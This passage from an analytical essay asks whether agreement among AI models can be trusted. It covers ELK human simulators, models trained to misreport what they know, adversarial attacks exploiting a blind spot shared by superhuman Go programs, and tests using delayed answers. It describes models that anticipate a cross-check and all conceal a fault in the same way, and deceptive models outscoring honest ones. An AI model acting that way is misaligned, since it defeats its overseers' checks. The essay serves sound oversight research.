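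| A thief takes it and fakes the video | It is there | "Gone" | "There" |

People can label the first two cases correctly, but not the third if the fake is good enough. If they label such a case anyway, they will get it wrong, and training will then favour the human simulator, which makes the same mistake. Christiano and colleagues are looking for training methods that work even in the worst case, so they only need to show that this one could produce a human simulator, not that it always will.

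Their example involves one system, but it extends to several. If three companies' models all learned to simulate human beliefs, all three would say that the stolen diamond is still there. The argument that errors scatter is weak here, because people who see the same convincing video will mostly believe the same thing. A benchmark of questions people can answer reliably wouldn't reveal the problem, because the three models could be highly accurate on those questions and make independent errors.

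Rewarding varied answers doesn't solve this. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict. A human simulator could earn that reward by choosing at random among the situations that fit the video. Its answers would vary more without containing any more of what the predictor knows.

Looking inside a model may work better. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors only when the prompt contained the name "Bob". Simple classifiers that read the models' activations, especially in the middle layers, could usually recover the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one. This suggests that some errors hidden by agreement could be detected from the models' activations. But the researchers had deliberately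 trained these models to misreport what they knew, and the method can't recover an answer that none of the models has worked out.

Models that anticipate the check might also agree for reasons unrelated to the question. A model that infers that a supervisor will compare its answer with others could give the answer it expects the others to give. Keeping the models apart would not prevent this, because each could, for example, choose the most conventional answer. If their training had also given them similar reasons to conceal a fault, they could all conceal it in the same way without communicating.

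### Superhuman Go programs with the same weakness

The board game Go provides direct evidence about errors shared by programs that exceed human ability. Players take turns placing stones, and a connected group of stones is captured when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to exploit KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

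The adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, yet it loses to amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

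Other superhuman programs have the same weakness. The adversary was trained only against KataGo, but without any changes it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These figures probably understate how much the programs share the weakness, because the adversary plans its moves by predicting KataGo's replies, and the other programs reply differently. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero without help from a computer. Other people reproduced it against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai, and *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, also lists Golaxy.

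KataGo's developer had already noticed the problem. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread started by RobertJasiek, the developer recalled testing Leela Zero, ELF and probably MiniGo on ring-shaped groups in about 2020 or 2021. The developer wrote that "all of them shared the same misevaluations". Comparing these programs' evaluations would therefore have been a poor way to detect the error, although even novice players can learn to defend against the attack that exploits it.

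The developer suspected that the programs' convolutional networks were the cause. These networks pass information across the board in small steps, and could learn a rule for judging groups that fails on rings. The developer stressed that this was unproven, and a later test found that it can't be the whole explanation. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a Go program that used a transformer instead. It played at the level of top professionals but lost 78% of games to a version of the adversary trained further against it. Tseng and colleagues think self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself, is a likely remaining cause.

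Defences mostly worked against known attacks and failed against new ones. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began running a small share of its training games from ring positions, after which the original adversary almost stopped winning. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against later versions of KataGo. They also ran nine rounds in which an adversary and a defender took turns improving. The table gives the results of new attacks using rings.

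| Defence | Positions searched per move | Games won by the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer instead of convolutional network | 65,536 | 78% |

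The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research. The 4% shows that one new attack hardly worked when the defender searched more, but another won 42% of games against the same defender when it searched 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without rings that won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.

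These results are from 2024 and earlier, so they don't show whether today's Go programs are still vulnerable. They also concern positions that an opponent deliberately creates. Many people had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Agreement among Go programs may therefore be very reliable in ordinary games. But an adversary trained to look for mistakes found the error, and auditing a random sample of positions on which the programs agree would probably miss it.

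Most of the programs also used similar methods based on self-play, so they may have had more in common than language models from different companies do. The evidence shows that superhuman ability does not by itself prevent shared errors, but not how common such errors are in other fields.

### When models disagree with the official answers

If models become more reliable than the people who write the tests, their agreement on an answer that differs from the official one could expose an error in the answer key. FrontierMath seems a good place to look for such errors. Epoch AI reported that reviews by a second expert had found errors in about one in 20 problems. It later assumed an error rate of 10%, which it considered cautious, and estimated that about 20% of the problems were too hard for the models of the time. The 2026 review then led to changes in 42% of the problems.

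Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after this correction, while the ranking of models stayed similar. One would expect this if models had solved some problems correctly but lost marks because of errors in the test.

It is less clear whether agreement between models exposed the errors. Epoch AI describes an AI-assisted review, to be followed by a thorough human review, and doesn't say that anything was flagged because models agreed. The correction shows that AI systems can help find mistakes that experts missed, but a single model could do that by checking a solution. The audit of the image benchmark MMStar used agreement directly, but it produced only a list of questions for people to review.

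When two models agree on an answer that contradicts the experts' answer key, the likely source of the error depends on how reliable the key is. Suppose the models give the same right answer to 36% of problems and the same wrong answer to 4%, and that their shared wrong answers never match the key. If 5% of the keyed answers are wrong, then among 1,000 problems the models will jointly contradict the key on 20 where it is wrong and 38 where it is right. The key is wrong in only about a third of these cases, so the models are probably mistaken. If 42% of the keyed answers are wrong, the models will contradict the key on 168 problems where it is wrong and 23 where it is right. The key is then wrong in 88% of cases, so the experts are probably mistaken.

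People could still confirm the errors in FrontierMath once alerted to them. If a question is too hard for anyone to recognise the right answer, and the models agree on an answer that differs from the official one, the supervisor has no one who can tell which is correct.

### Waiting for the answer

A supervisor can test whether agreement indicates truth by using questions that nobody can answer today but whose answers will be known later. The supervisor records several models' answers now, notes where they agree, and then counts how many of the agreed answers turn out to be right.

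Mathematics can supply such answers through formal proofs, which a computer program checks step by step. This checking doesn't require understanding the mathematics or trusting the model that wrote the proof. Epoch AI has built a test from 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, using a checker designed to withstand attempts to cheat. A supervisor could ask several models whether an open conjecture is true, and compare their answers with a proof or disproof found later.

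The translation into formal language can still be wrong. An existing project had translated 50 of the 68 problems, and Epoch AI had AI systems translate the other 18. These translations passed an initial review, but Epoch AI warns that its staff are not experts in the formal language and that errors may remain. If several models misread a problem in the same way, they could agree on a formal statement that doesn't match it, and the checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

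Proofs in ordinary language need human judges. Scientific American describes a test in which paid experts met at Harvard for two days to grade AI-written proofs of research problems. Grading a typical proof takes about half a year. The experts counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, but some proofs were borderline. Such a test works only as long as experts can follow the proofs.

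Forecasts can be checked against events, so scoring them depends less on human judgement. But a single failure doesn't show that a forecast was bad, since good forecasts of 90% should fail one time in ten. Suppose several models all give a 90% probability to each of 50 separate events. About 45 should happen. If only 35 do, bad luck is very unlikely to explain it, and the models probably share a mistaken view. The test is weaker if many of the events depend on the same election or war, because one surprise could make many forecasts fail together. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made correlated forecasting errors, but that doesn't show how often the forecasts they agree on come true.

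In science, experiments can expose an error that models share, as radar measurements did for earlier estimates of the speed of light. Models could predict the results of experiments that nobody has run. An experiment is most informative if its result doesn't rely on the same theory or data as the predictions, because otherwise it could repeat the shared error.

A quicker test uses questions whose answers the researchers know but withhold from a weaker judge. Qiu and colleagues did this with small expert models and got mixed results, since deceptive models sometimes outscored honest ones.

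This kind of trial could also test the argument about human simulators. Researchers could train several strong models on labels from a weak judge, then ask them questions that the judge reliably gets wrong. If the models agree on the judge's mistakes, they have learned to give the answers the judge would give. The student models in Goel and colleagues' experiment did not simply copy their supervisors, but people knew the answers to all the questions, so the models could have learned many of the answers from human writing.

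Delayed answers are also few and unrepresentative. If several models agreed on all 68 of the Erdős problems and were right every time, their error rate on similar problems could be as high as 4%, at 95% confidence. People and models are also likely to solve the easier problems first. Suppose the models agree on 100 open questions, 40 are settled within two years, and the models were right on 38 of those. Their accuracy is 95% on the settled questions, but could be anywhere from 38% to 98% on all 100.
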